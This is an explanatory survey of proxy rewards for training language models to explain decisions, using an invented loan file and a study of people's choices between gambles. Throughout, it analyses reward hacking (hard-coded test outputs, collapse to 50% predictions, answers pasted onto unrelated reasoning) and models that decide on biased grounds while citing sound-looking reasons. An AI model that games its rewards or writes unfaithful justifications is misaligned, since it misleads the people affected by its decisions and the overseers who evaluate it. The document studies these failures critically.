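# Training language models to explain decisions without human-written explanations: proxy rewards and how they fail

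## Why decisions are plentiful and explanations scarce

Institutions routinely record decisions but seldom the reasons for them. A bank's files show which loans it approved, a cancer registry shows a diagnosis for each report, and a survey shows what share of people picked option B. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a given text with likely words, can supply reasons for any of these decisions on request. These reasons usually read well, but it is harder to tell whether they are good, and harder still to express their quality as a number that a training procedure can use.

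For years, researchers mostly avoided the problem by having people write explanations and training a model to produce similar ones. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) called this the dominant approach in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. The alternative starts from only the recorded outcome, the *decision label*, and scores each generated explanation with a measure that a computer can calculate. The measure might be whether the text ends in the recorded decision, whether a reader can predict the decision from it, whether it matches how the model behaves, or whether its argument passes automatic checks. Any such score is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality researchers actually want.

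### One application, three explanations

Take an invented loan application as a running example. The applicant takes home $3,000 a month, owes $42,000, pays $1,500 a month on that debt, and missed three payments in the past year. The form also carries its date of submission, a Monday. The decision label is "refuse". A model might write any of these:

- "Repayments already take half of the applicant's income, and the applicant missed three payments in the past year. A further loan would probably go unpaid. Refuse."
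- "This application does not meet the standard for approval. Refuse."
- "The applicant sent in the form on a Monday. Refuse."

The explanation about debt is *sound*, meaning that the file supports its facts and its conclusion follows from them. The one about "the standard for approval" only restates the decision. The one about Monday cites a fact that is true but irrelevant. An *outcome reward* is 1 if the final decision matches the label and 0 otherwise, so all three explanations earn 1. A careful weighing of the same facts that narrowly favored "approve" would earn 0.

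More files solve only part of the problem. If a model really refused every Monday application, its decisions would soon conflict with the labels and its reward would fall. But a model that decides by debt and then cites Mondays in its explanation would keep getting full reward, however many files the bank supplied.

### What one might want from an explanation

Besides a correct decision and a sound argument, one may want an explanation that is plausible or faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating these last two properties. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. If the loan model does react to Mondays, through some quirk of its training data, then the Monday explanation is the faithful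 one. The explanation about debt is sound and plausible, but false as an account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it can have legal consequences. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. They also reject judging explanations against correct answers, because it should be possible to explain a model's mistakes as faithfully as its successes. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explaining involves simplifying and so loses something, and they ask for measures of how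 faithful an explanation is.

Usefulness to a reader is another separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Some later work aims directly at usefulness. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a model to write explanations that help people decide well, and treats that goal as separate from faithfulness.

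It also matters whose decision is being explained. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the model, but a loan officer wrote "refuse" in the loan file, and may have been thinking of the debt, a monthly quota or the applicant's accent. We can test the model by deleting the missed payments from the input and seeing whether its decision changes, but we can't run that test on the officer. Sometimes no single person made the decision. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses data on the proportion of people who chose each of two gambles, and an explanation of why 71% took option B is a theory about a group. A proxy reward that suits the model's decision may be wrong for the officer's or the group's, and papers in this area do not always specify whose decision is being explained.

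### The trouble with asking people

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons, but this takes longer than asking only for their decisions. How much longer depends on the task. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies. A judgement took about 57 seconds, and talking through the reasons afterwards, over a replay of the session, took 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, roughly five times as long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that a plain comparison of two long responses took 419 seconds, and that it took only 9% longer (455 seconds) when annotators also marked particular passages. These results are compatible because annotators who must read slowly to decide have already done most of the work of finding reasons, and marking a passage is quicker than talking. Neither figure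 covers archives, where the decisions are already recorded but the reasons would have to come from someone who has moved on or forgotten.

Paying extra for explanations may not be worthwhile for anyone who only wants accurate decisions. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used specialists' highlights of the words that justified a diagnosis in cancer pathology reports. Adding 96,679 highlights to the training data raised a model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of further labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the reports, which average nearly 600 words against 14 for a highlight, and highlights are not written reasons. Still, the result suggests why an institution with a fixed budget would keep collecting labels.

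Human-written explanations can also be poor, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found when they reviewed 65 datasets of them in *Teach Me to Explain*. In CoS-E, a collection of 10,962 crowdsourced explanations for answers to commonsense questions, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 different items, probably all written by one annotator. The much larger e-SNLI has about 569,000 items, each with an explanation of whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators filtered out text that fit any of 56 uninformative templates, but what remained still largely followed 28 others. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not think templates are always bad, since some tasks invite them. They worry more about the common practice of having annotators explain labels that someone else assigned. An annotator who doubts the label can only hypothesize or guess at the reason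 for it. A person hired today to explain the loan officer's old refusals would likewise be explaining someone else's decisions.

If Tan (2021) is right in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, more careful hiring would not remove the difficulty. Tan draws on psychology to argue that people can make a decision without being able to explain it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. People also misreport their own reasons. In studies of admission decisions, participants cited legitimate information to justify preferences based on race, so a loan officer's stated reasons may not be the true ones either. Everyday explanations leave out most of the steps. One e-SNLI annotator, asked to explain why "Men are attending a festival" follows from a sentence about men at a gay pride festival, wrote that the men are attending the festival.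 This restates the conclusion, as the loan explanation about "the standard for approval" did. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022) found that people's explanations get worse on hard cases, although less so than those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

So a *reference explanation*, one that a person has written or approved as the standard for others, may set a low bar. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's human ones in 79% of comparisons, and the human ones in 7%. The poor quality of CoS-E's explanations explains the margin as much as the quality of GPT-3's does. Workers were about evenly split between GPT-3 and ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the same questions, and they preferred e-SNLI's human explanations to GPT-3's by 50% to 41%.

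One finding suggests that the scarcity of human explanations matters less than it seems. *WT5?!* (2020) reports that a model trained on just 100 of them wrote free-text explanations similar in quality, on manual inspection, to those of a model trained on the full set. For highlights, however, quality dropped with fewer explanations, and on one dataset of film reviews it fell to near zero as the number approached 100. Almost anyone could collect 100 explanations, but they teach a model to write like the dataset, which may or may not be useful.

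Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They used T5, a small language model by present standards, in two roles. An explainer, trained on human-written explanations, produced an explanation from a question and its five answer options, and a reader then chose the answer. They trained one explainer on CoS-E and another on ECQA, generated explanations for every question, and trained readers on the results. The explainers learned to produce text of the right kind, but it made the reader less accurate. The reader answered 57.0% of questions correctly with no explanation, 43.9% with explanations from the CoS-E explainer (a loss of 13.1 percentage points), and 44.6% with those from the ECQA explainer (a loss of 12.4). The gain or loss from adding an explanation is called *simulatability*.

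Sun and colleagues suspect that the generated text added too much noise. Another likely cause is that the explainer did not know the right answer and misled the reader whenever it argued for a wrong one. They say a stronger model might write better explanations, and the figures are not an estimate for 2026 models. Even for those models, imitating human explanations does not by itself make an explanation informative.

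Human-written explanations, by contrast, raised the reader's accuracy to 78.5% with CoS-E and 96.6% with ECQA. Much of that was *label leakage*, in which the text gives the answer away without giving reasons for it. People who saw only the explanation and the options could still pick the right answer for 43% of CoS-E items and 78% of ECQA items. Sun and colleagues judged that 88% of the CoS-E explanations they classified contained no background knowledge that would help anyone answer. Explanations can also help without leaking the answer. On QuaRTz, a dataset whose makers wrote general statements that do not reveal the answer, accuracy rose from 70.9% without the statements to 81.5% for a reader that trained and answered with them. A score that only counts correct answers does not separate this kind of help from leakage.

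### Training against a score

If imitation is unreliable, one can let the model write its own explanations and reinforce the better ones. This is reinforcement learning, and the version most used in this area is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Zhu and colleagues sampled 12 answers per problem and defined the *advantage* of answer *i*, which sets the direction and strength of the push, as

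$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where *R* is the reward and *G* the number of answers in the group. (Other versions also divide by the spread of rewards within the group.) Put the three loan explanations in a group with a fourth that ends in "approve". The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and the advantages are +0.25 three times and −0.75 once. Training then encourages the explanation about debt and the explanation about Monday equally. If all four had ended in "refuse", every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the file.

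*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, works from pairs. Someone, or some scoring program, marks one explanation as better than another for the same case, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. With *x* for the case, *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred text and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

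Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the starting model. A pair can record, for example, that the explanation about debt is better than the one about Monday, which the outcome reward cannot do. But the preference has to come from somewhere other than the decision label.

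GRPO also uses the starting model, to penalize drift. Training subtracts a term proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it began with. The idea is that the starting model writes sensible prose, so text that scores well but that the starting model would almost never have produced is suspect. Zhu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001, which leaves the model quite free to drift.

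The penalty guards against *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives standard examples, including an agent in a racing game that circles to pick up points and never finishes the race, and language models that pass a programmer's tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one under strong pressure to improve it. The paper also calls hacking inevitable wherever a compressed score replaces a rich goal, which seems too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank answers perfectly well for a particular task, and that hacking requires both an error in the score and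 an optimiser able to exploit it.

However, even a simple optimiser can exploit a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose one loan explanation in a hundred cites a lending rule that does not exist, and the scoring program gives those explanations its highest scores. If we keep only the top-scoring explanation from every twelve, about 11% of those kept will cite an invented rule. If we train the model on them and repeat the process, citing invented rules becomes normal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists the drift penalty among several existing defences, and argues that most of them either require knowing the flaw in advance or fix it once without watching for the next.

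## Rewarding only the correct decision

The outcome reward has fewer flaws for an optimiser to exploit than most scores, because it doesn't depend on a judge's taste or a scoring model's blind spots. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the model being trained, and *ReLaX* (2025) credits them with avoiding the subjective bias and reward hacking that come with learned preferences. Both refer to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A bank's labels are just as easy to check, because people can agree that the file records a refusal even if they disagree with the refusal.

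Rewarding only the correct decision can influence explanations if the model writes its explanation first, because the decision can then depend on it. An explanation that gets the applicant's debts wrong will tend to lead to the wrong decision. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that explanations leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. It is plausible that this holds on average.

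Training a model on its own solutions, selected for correct answers, can also work better than training it to imitate people. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-M, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 58.6% of the test problems after training on human-written solutions and 74.7% after training on its own selected solutions. The researchers suggest that imitation prioritises wording over reasoning, because it takes far more information to specify how someone words a chain of reasoning than to specify the reasoning itself.

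### Selecting words from the input

The approach is older than large language models. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The ratings were the labels, and the training data did not show which words justified them.

Their system has a selector, which marks each word of a review to keep or drop, and a predictor, which sees only the kept words and estimates the rating. Training adjusts both to minimise

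$$\lVert \text{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here *y* is the true rating, enc(*z*, *x*) is the predictor's estimate, and *z*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 if it drops it. The λ<sub>1</sub> term penalizes every word kept, since otherwise the selector could keep the whole review. The λ<sub>2</sub> term penalizes every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. There are too many possible selections to try them all, so training samples a few, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more probable.

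For appearance, 96% of the words the selector kept came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention model, which weighs words instead of choosing them, scored 81%, 88% and 65% respectively when it selected similar amounts of text. The selector's results are good for a method that learned from ratings alone, although a word can be in the right sentence without being the reason for the rating.

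Beers that look good also tend to smell good, however. The correlation between ratings averaged 63.5%, so a system could predict the smell rating from words about color. For each aspect, Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged. They left out taste because it was still too closely correlated with the overall rating. A bank would have the same problem if applicants with heavy debts also tended to live in particular districts.

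Extraction has one advantage over free writing. The selector cannot restate the decision, because the application form does not contain the word "refuse". However, the two parts train together, so they could still develop a code. In beer reviews, for example, keeping a comma could signal that the beer is good.

### Keeping the reasoning that worked

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, lets the model write its own reasons over repeated rounds. Zelikman and colleagues started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked explanations.

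1. The model reads the worked examples and then a question, and writes an explanation followed by an answer.
2. A program keeps the explanations that end in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks again. If the new explanation ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on everything kept, and the result starts the next round.

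STaR uses hints because a model trained only on its successes learns nothing from the questions it keeps failing. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%. Hints helped most in arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. On GSM8K they made little difference (10.1% without, 10.7% with).

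A model that justifies an answer it has been shown guesses at the reasons, much like the annotators who explained labels someone else had assigned. GPT-J was asked where an American town's courthouse is likely to be and given the hint "center of town". It wrote that a capital city is the location of a state's capital, and concluded "center of town". In some runs Zelikman and colleagues left hints in the training examples, and the model learned to follow the hint regardless of its argument. In one explanation, a man waits for his wife at the airport, but the final answer is "train station". *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) uses a related method in which the model continues from the opening of a correct solution instead. Someone must supply that solution, so a decision label is not enough.

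Outcome-reward reinforcement learning is GRPO with the outcome reward as its score. It uses no hints and reinforces the sampled explanations that end in the correct decision. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trace its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Zhu and colleagues apply it to people's choices between gambles. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, STaR approximates the same procedure, because discarding an explanation is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0.

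STaR and reinforcement learning sample differently. STaR takes the model's most probable text. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working degenerated into nonsense. Reinforcement learning has to sample randomly because the model can't learn from a group of identical texts. Phan and colleagues also sampled randomly and saw correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, but accuracy still improved on most of their tasks. They think this may be because they started with a stronger model.

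### The common objective

All of these methods treat the explanation as a *latent variable*, something that the records leave out but that the model places between the case and the decision. Write *x* for the case, *r* for the explanation and *y* for the decision. The model writes *r* with probability *p*(*r* | *x*) and then decides *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). The product is the probability of getting that explanation and that decision together. Adding up over all possible explanations gives the probability of the decision:

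$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

Let *y* be the decision on record. The outcome reward is 1 when the model reaches that decision and 0 otherwise, so its average over many samples is *p*(*y* | *x*). Maximising the outcome reward therefore means maximising this sum.

The sum can grow in two ways. The model can write more of the explanations after which it tends to decide correctly, as the optimistic argument assumes. Or it can become more likely to decide correctly after the explanations it already writes, for instance by learning to refuse this kind of applicant whatever the explanation says. Lei and colleagues largely prevent the second because their predictor receives only the selected words. A language model usually still has access to the whole application when it decides, so it can refuse because of the debts listed there even if its explanation is irrelevant.

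The sum also stays the same when probability moves between explanations that lead to the right decision equally often. Suppose the model writes about debt on 10% of attempts, about "the standard for approval" on 50% and about Mondays on 20%, and correctly refuses after all three. The other 20% of attempts end in "approve". The probability of the correct decision is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the model wrote about debt on 50% of attempts and "the standard for approval" on 10%.

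Phan and colleagues derive what happens when training maximises the logarithm of the sum. If each explanation fixes its decision, then

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)$$

where *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) is the probability of an explanation given that the attempt ended correctly. In the example this is 12.5% for debt, 62.5% for "the standard" and 25% for Mondays. Training pulls the model toward its own explanations, minus the ones that ended in "approve", in the proportions they already had.

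### One update on the loan file

A toy model can illustrate how an update uses the advantages of the four loan explanations. The model can write only those four texts, and each starts with a probability of 25%. It stores a score for each text, and a text's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With a suitable step size, one update adds each text's advantage to its score.

| Explanation | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
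|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and missed payments, refuse | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 29.7% |
| "The standard for approval", refuse | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 29.7% |
| Sent in on a Monday, refuse | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 29.7% |
| Careful weighing, approve | 0 | −0.75 | 25% | 10.9% |

The update raises the chance of a correct decision from 75% to 89%, but the share of refusals with a sound explanation stays at one in three. The careful weighing becomes less than half as likely as before, although a loan officer might have learned more from it than from "the standard for approval".

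Chance and the model's existing habits can shift the probabilities further. Suppose the text about "the standard" had appeared twice in the group and the Monday text not at all. The rewards would be the same, but the text about "the standard" would receive its +0.25 twice and rise to 37%, against 29% for the debt explanation. If a model starts out writing mostly formulaic refusals, training will reinforce them more often because the model samples them more often.

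A real model uses the same parameters for all texts and files, so sound reasoning has some chance of becoming more common than unsound reasoning. Adding up repayments, unlike reasoning about Mondays, also helps with the next applicant. But sound reasoning has this advantage only if the decision follows from what the model wrote.

### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

Several methods optimize the probability of the correct answer, summed over possible explanations, more directly than by counting correct samples. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps one explanation in memory for each question. In every round, the model writes a new explanation, which replaces the old one if it leads to the right answer. The model then trains on the correct explanations in memory, so it can keep learning from a hard question even when its newest explanation fails. On 27 reasoning tasks from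 BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE found an explanation leading to the right answer for 98.8% of the training questions, while STaR did so for 91.6%.

They also trained a second model, a guide that could see the answer, to propose explanations. At first its explanations shrank until they were empty. With careful tuning the guide wrote at normal length, but it mostly produced ordinary reasoning, right or wrong, and then pasted in the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide's text and the unhinted model's was 0.61 nats up to the final answer and about 42.5 nats in the answer itself.

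TRICE maximises the logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*), while ordinary outcome-reward training maximises *p*(*y* | *x*) itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the ordinary objective is a first-order approximation of the logarithm. The logarithm's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1/*p*(*y* | *x*), so a file that the model gets right 1% of the time counts 100 times as much as in ordinary training, and one it gets right 90% of the time counts about 1.1 times as much. This could matter a good deal for accuracy on hard files, but it does not help separate a sound explanation from an empty one for the same file, because both get the same factor.

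Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, don't sample the answer at all. Their method, LaTRO, has the model write an explanation, then appends the known answer and computes how probable the model finds it. The reward is

$$\log p(y\mid x,r)-\beta\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{p_0(r\mid x)}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and the second term penalizes drift from it. Zhou and colleagues' method, VeriFree, uses the probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) as the reward, without the logarithm. When only one answer string is correct, this has the same average as the 0/1 reward but less noise, because the model's actual chance of answering correctly replaces a single random draw. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, it took a small model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%, about level with training against a separate checking model (47.0%). Most subjects improved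 a lot. Mathematics went from 38.9% to 64.1%, but law only from 17.3% to 20.0%.

Zhou and colleagues object that LaTRO, besides rewarding the explanation, trains the model to produce the known answer after whatever explanation it has just written, with equal weight each time. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples and the right answer is 6, the model still learns to write 6. VeriFree scales this part of the training by the answer's probability, so an explanation that leads to a different answer contributes little. But according to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), this means the model learns nothing when it starts with almost no chance of producing the right answer.

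Later methods vary the formula. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), and *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds up their logarithms. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that RLPR's reward agrees well with human labels, scoring about 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, against 0.61 for a rule-based checker. This is useful when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, but a bank doesn't need it if its only answers are "approve" and "refuse".

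The bank would get a finer reward, though, and this breaks the tie in the loan group. Suppose the model would go on to refuse with probability 0.99 after the text about "the standard", 0.90 after the one about debt, 0.60 after the one about Monday and 0.05 after the careful weighing. The average is 0.635, so the advantages are +0.355, +0.265, −0.035 and −0.585. The Monday text now has a slightly negative advantage, which is an improvement. But the text about "the standard" has the largest advantage, because it nearly states the decision. RLPR also subtracts the score the model gets with no explanation, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). This lowers every score in the group by the same amount, so, clipping aside, the order stays the same.

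### When the decision needs the reasoning

The outcome reward is easiest to justify when the model needs the reasoning to reach the decision. A rough test is to train the model to answer directly and see how much worse it does. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues' model got 19.4% when it answered directly and 74.7% when it wrote an explanation first, so when it reached the right number, it had probably used the explanation to do some of the arithmetic. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks the figures were 70.4% and 72.8%, so the model could have given most of those answers without writing an explanation. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning on either benchmark.

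Rewarding only the correct decision also works less well when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons properly on 30% of its attempts, deciding correctly in 90% of those, and guesses on the other 70%. If the answer is a number with thousands of possible values, nearly every text that earns the reward contains proper reasoning. With five options, the share falls to about 66%, and with two options to 44%. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants and the model always guesses "refuse", it falls to about a third. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and leave open how to filter them out.

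Even with five answer options, bad arguments passed STaR's filter. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model answered, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree", and since "tree" is correct, the filter would keep this explanation. On GSM8K, when the model's solution took far fewer steps than the human one, the model had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. Training still seems to have helped, since crowdworkers somewhat preferred STaR's explanations to those GPT-J wrote before training.

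Rewarding only the correct decision is a poor way to teach a model to explain loan decisions. A formula using a few numbers from the form can predict most of them without any prose, and a model that guesses has only two answers to choose between. The labels also carry over any bias in the officers' past decisions. Zelikman and colleagues caution that STaR amplifies any bias that helps to match the labels, and that a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write an unbiased justification for it. If the bank's officers used to turn down applicants from certain districts, a model could learn to refuse applicants by district, cite debt as the reason, and receive the full reward on every file.

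## Explaining people's choices from choice data alone

Choices between gambles suit the outcome reward better than loan decisions do. The label is the share of people who chose an option, so a model can't match it by guessing yes or no. Psychologists also have decades of theories about why people choose as they do. Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used choices13k, the largest available collection of such choices. They trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 13,102 problems and kept 1,462 others for testing.

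The instructions told the model to act as a psychological theorist, explain its reasoning step by step, and then estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. With *o*<sub>B</sub> for the predicted share choosing option B and *p*<sub>B</sub> for the observed share, the reward is

$$R = 1-|o_B-p_B|$$

or 0 if the two predicted shares do not add up to 100%. The model could earn another 0.5 for format: 0.25 for giving exactly one prediction in the required form, and 0.25 for putting it after the reasoning. Neither reward depends on what the explanation says.

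In one problem, option A is $27 for sure, and option B is a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. B is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people chose it. Suppose four of the model's attempts predict that 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% of people will choose B. Their rewards are 0.69, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.81, the average is 0.845, and the advantages are −0.155, +0.045, +0.145 and −0.035. An explanation with wrong arithmetic that predicts 70% therefore gets a higher reward than one with correct arithmetic that predicts 60%.

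A prediction of 50% would score 0.79 here, which is good for an answer that requires no reasoning, and 50% is also the most common share in choices13k. Zhu and colleagues first used the original version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. The model learned to compute the *expected value* (average payoff) of both options and then predict 50% for every problem. They attribute this to the division, because it gives extra weight to problems on which all the attempts receive nearly the same reward. Removing the division helped, but other reward formulas and bonuses for varied predictions did not.

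### What the model learned

The model's mean squared error on the test problems fell from 0.0694 before training to 0.0148 after. This measure is the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares, written as fractions. The typical error fell from roughly 26 percentage points to 12.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two copies of the model to state the percentages without explaining them. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an error of 0.0144. Fine-tuning in the style of Centaur, an earlier model of human behavior that learns only from the words or figures recording people's choices, gave 0.0155. The differences in error among these two copies and the model trained with reinforcement learning are not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning took four H100 chips 80 hours, while each kind of fine-tuning took one A100 chip about 5 hours, so anyone who only wants predictions has little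 reason to train the model to explain them.

The case for the method therefore depends on the explanations. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to label the psychological mechanisms in them. Expected value and risk aversion (a preference for safer options) were the most common, each appearing in roughly 29% to 36% of the reasoning steps. Loss aversion (minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain) and the certainty effect (an extra liking for sure outcomes) were much less common. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. That seems premature, because the model that wrote the explanations already compared expected values and discussed attitudes to risk before training, so the counts may reflect how it already reasoned as much as how people choose.

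Zhu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, to compare ten pairs of explanations each. One explanation in each pair came from the model before training and the other from the model after training, with the final predictions removed. The volunteers found the trained model's explanation more reasonable in 61.5% of trials, with a standard error of 5.2 points. This is slightly better than chance, and it measures plausibility. GPT-4.1 also scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 during training. Its scores rose a little, levelled off after the first of three passes through the data, and slipped slightly toward the end. Prediction error reached its lowest point late in the third pass, so the later gains in prediction did not come with explanations that GPT-4.1 rated higher.

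The method also needs a capable starting model. With Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, reinforcement learning gave an error of 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 and 0.0163 for the two kinds of fine-tuning. Gemma hardly ever computed expected values in its explanations. Zhu and colleagues think that this training mostly brings out theories the model has already learned. They doubt that it would have produced prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, in a model trained before that theory existed.

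Yes-or-no decisions may be harder to learn from than percentages. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given point in a group conversation. They measured performance with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both decisions equal weight. The model scored 0.536 before training with an outcome reward and 0.520 afterwards, a difference within the noise between runs. A copy trained to decide without reasoning scored 0.620. Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to conversations in which every sampled attempt made the same wrong decision, which made all the advantages zero. Predicted percentages are rarely identical, so the gambling model probably had this problem less often.

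### Wang's objection

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that accurate predictions and plausible explanations don't show that the trained model explains people's decisions. He separates three claims that need different evidence. Accuracy on new problems supports the claim that a model predicts decisions, and ratings of plausibility support the claim that it produces good-sounding reasons. The claim that it explains decisions requires evidence that its account tracks whatever produced or shaped those decisions. Wang uses the gambling study as his worked example, and would credit such a study with prediction, plausible reasons and perhaps some hypotheses worth testing.

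His main argument is that weaker systems could pass the same evaluations:

- a predictor that gives no reasons;
- a predictor followed by a narrator, which puts the predicted choice into words;
- a generator that is told the decision and writes reasons for it;
- a narrator that retrieves textbook theories or published experiments;
- a generator tuned to sound plausible to judges.

Some research on lending already pairs a predictive model with a language model that explains its predictions. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a machine learning model put an applicant's credit risk at 70%, far above the 25% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote the refusal letter, which gives the length of the loan as the main reason and suggests requesting a term closer to 18 months. That reason may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell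 from how well the letter is written.

Wang sets four requirements for anyone who wants to claim more than prediction and plausible reasons:

1. State what the explanation is supposed to be right about. It might be how heavily people weigh losses, which rule they follow, what they pay attention to, or how different types of people make up the population.
2. Rule out the weaker systems that the study's own design makes likely.
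3. Use evidence suited to the claim. For attention, this could be eye movements. For loss aversion, it could be whether choices change when the experimenter shifts the point from which people count gains and losses.
4. Limit the claim to the task, the population and the level of analysis that the study tested.

The $27 gamble shows why prediction alone isn't enough. One theory might be that 71% of people always take the higher average payoff and the rest always take the sure thing. Another might be that everyone compares the averages roughly and makes more mistakes when they are close. Both can predict 71%. If the $92 prize were $47, option B would be worth $27.20 on average, barely more than the sure $27. The first theory would still predict 71%, while the second would predict a share not far above 50%.

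With 13,102 problems, choices13k must rule out many simple theories like these. But the model doesn't have to apply the same theory to every problem. GPT-4.1 found 33 mechanisms in at least ten problems each, including opposites such as risk aversion and risk seeking, or using expected value and neglecting it. A model that can combine mechanisms differently for each gamble can account for almost any share. Wang similarly says that adding psychological terms broadens a story without making it easier to test.

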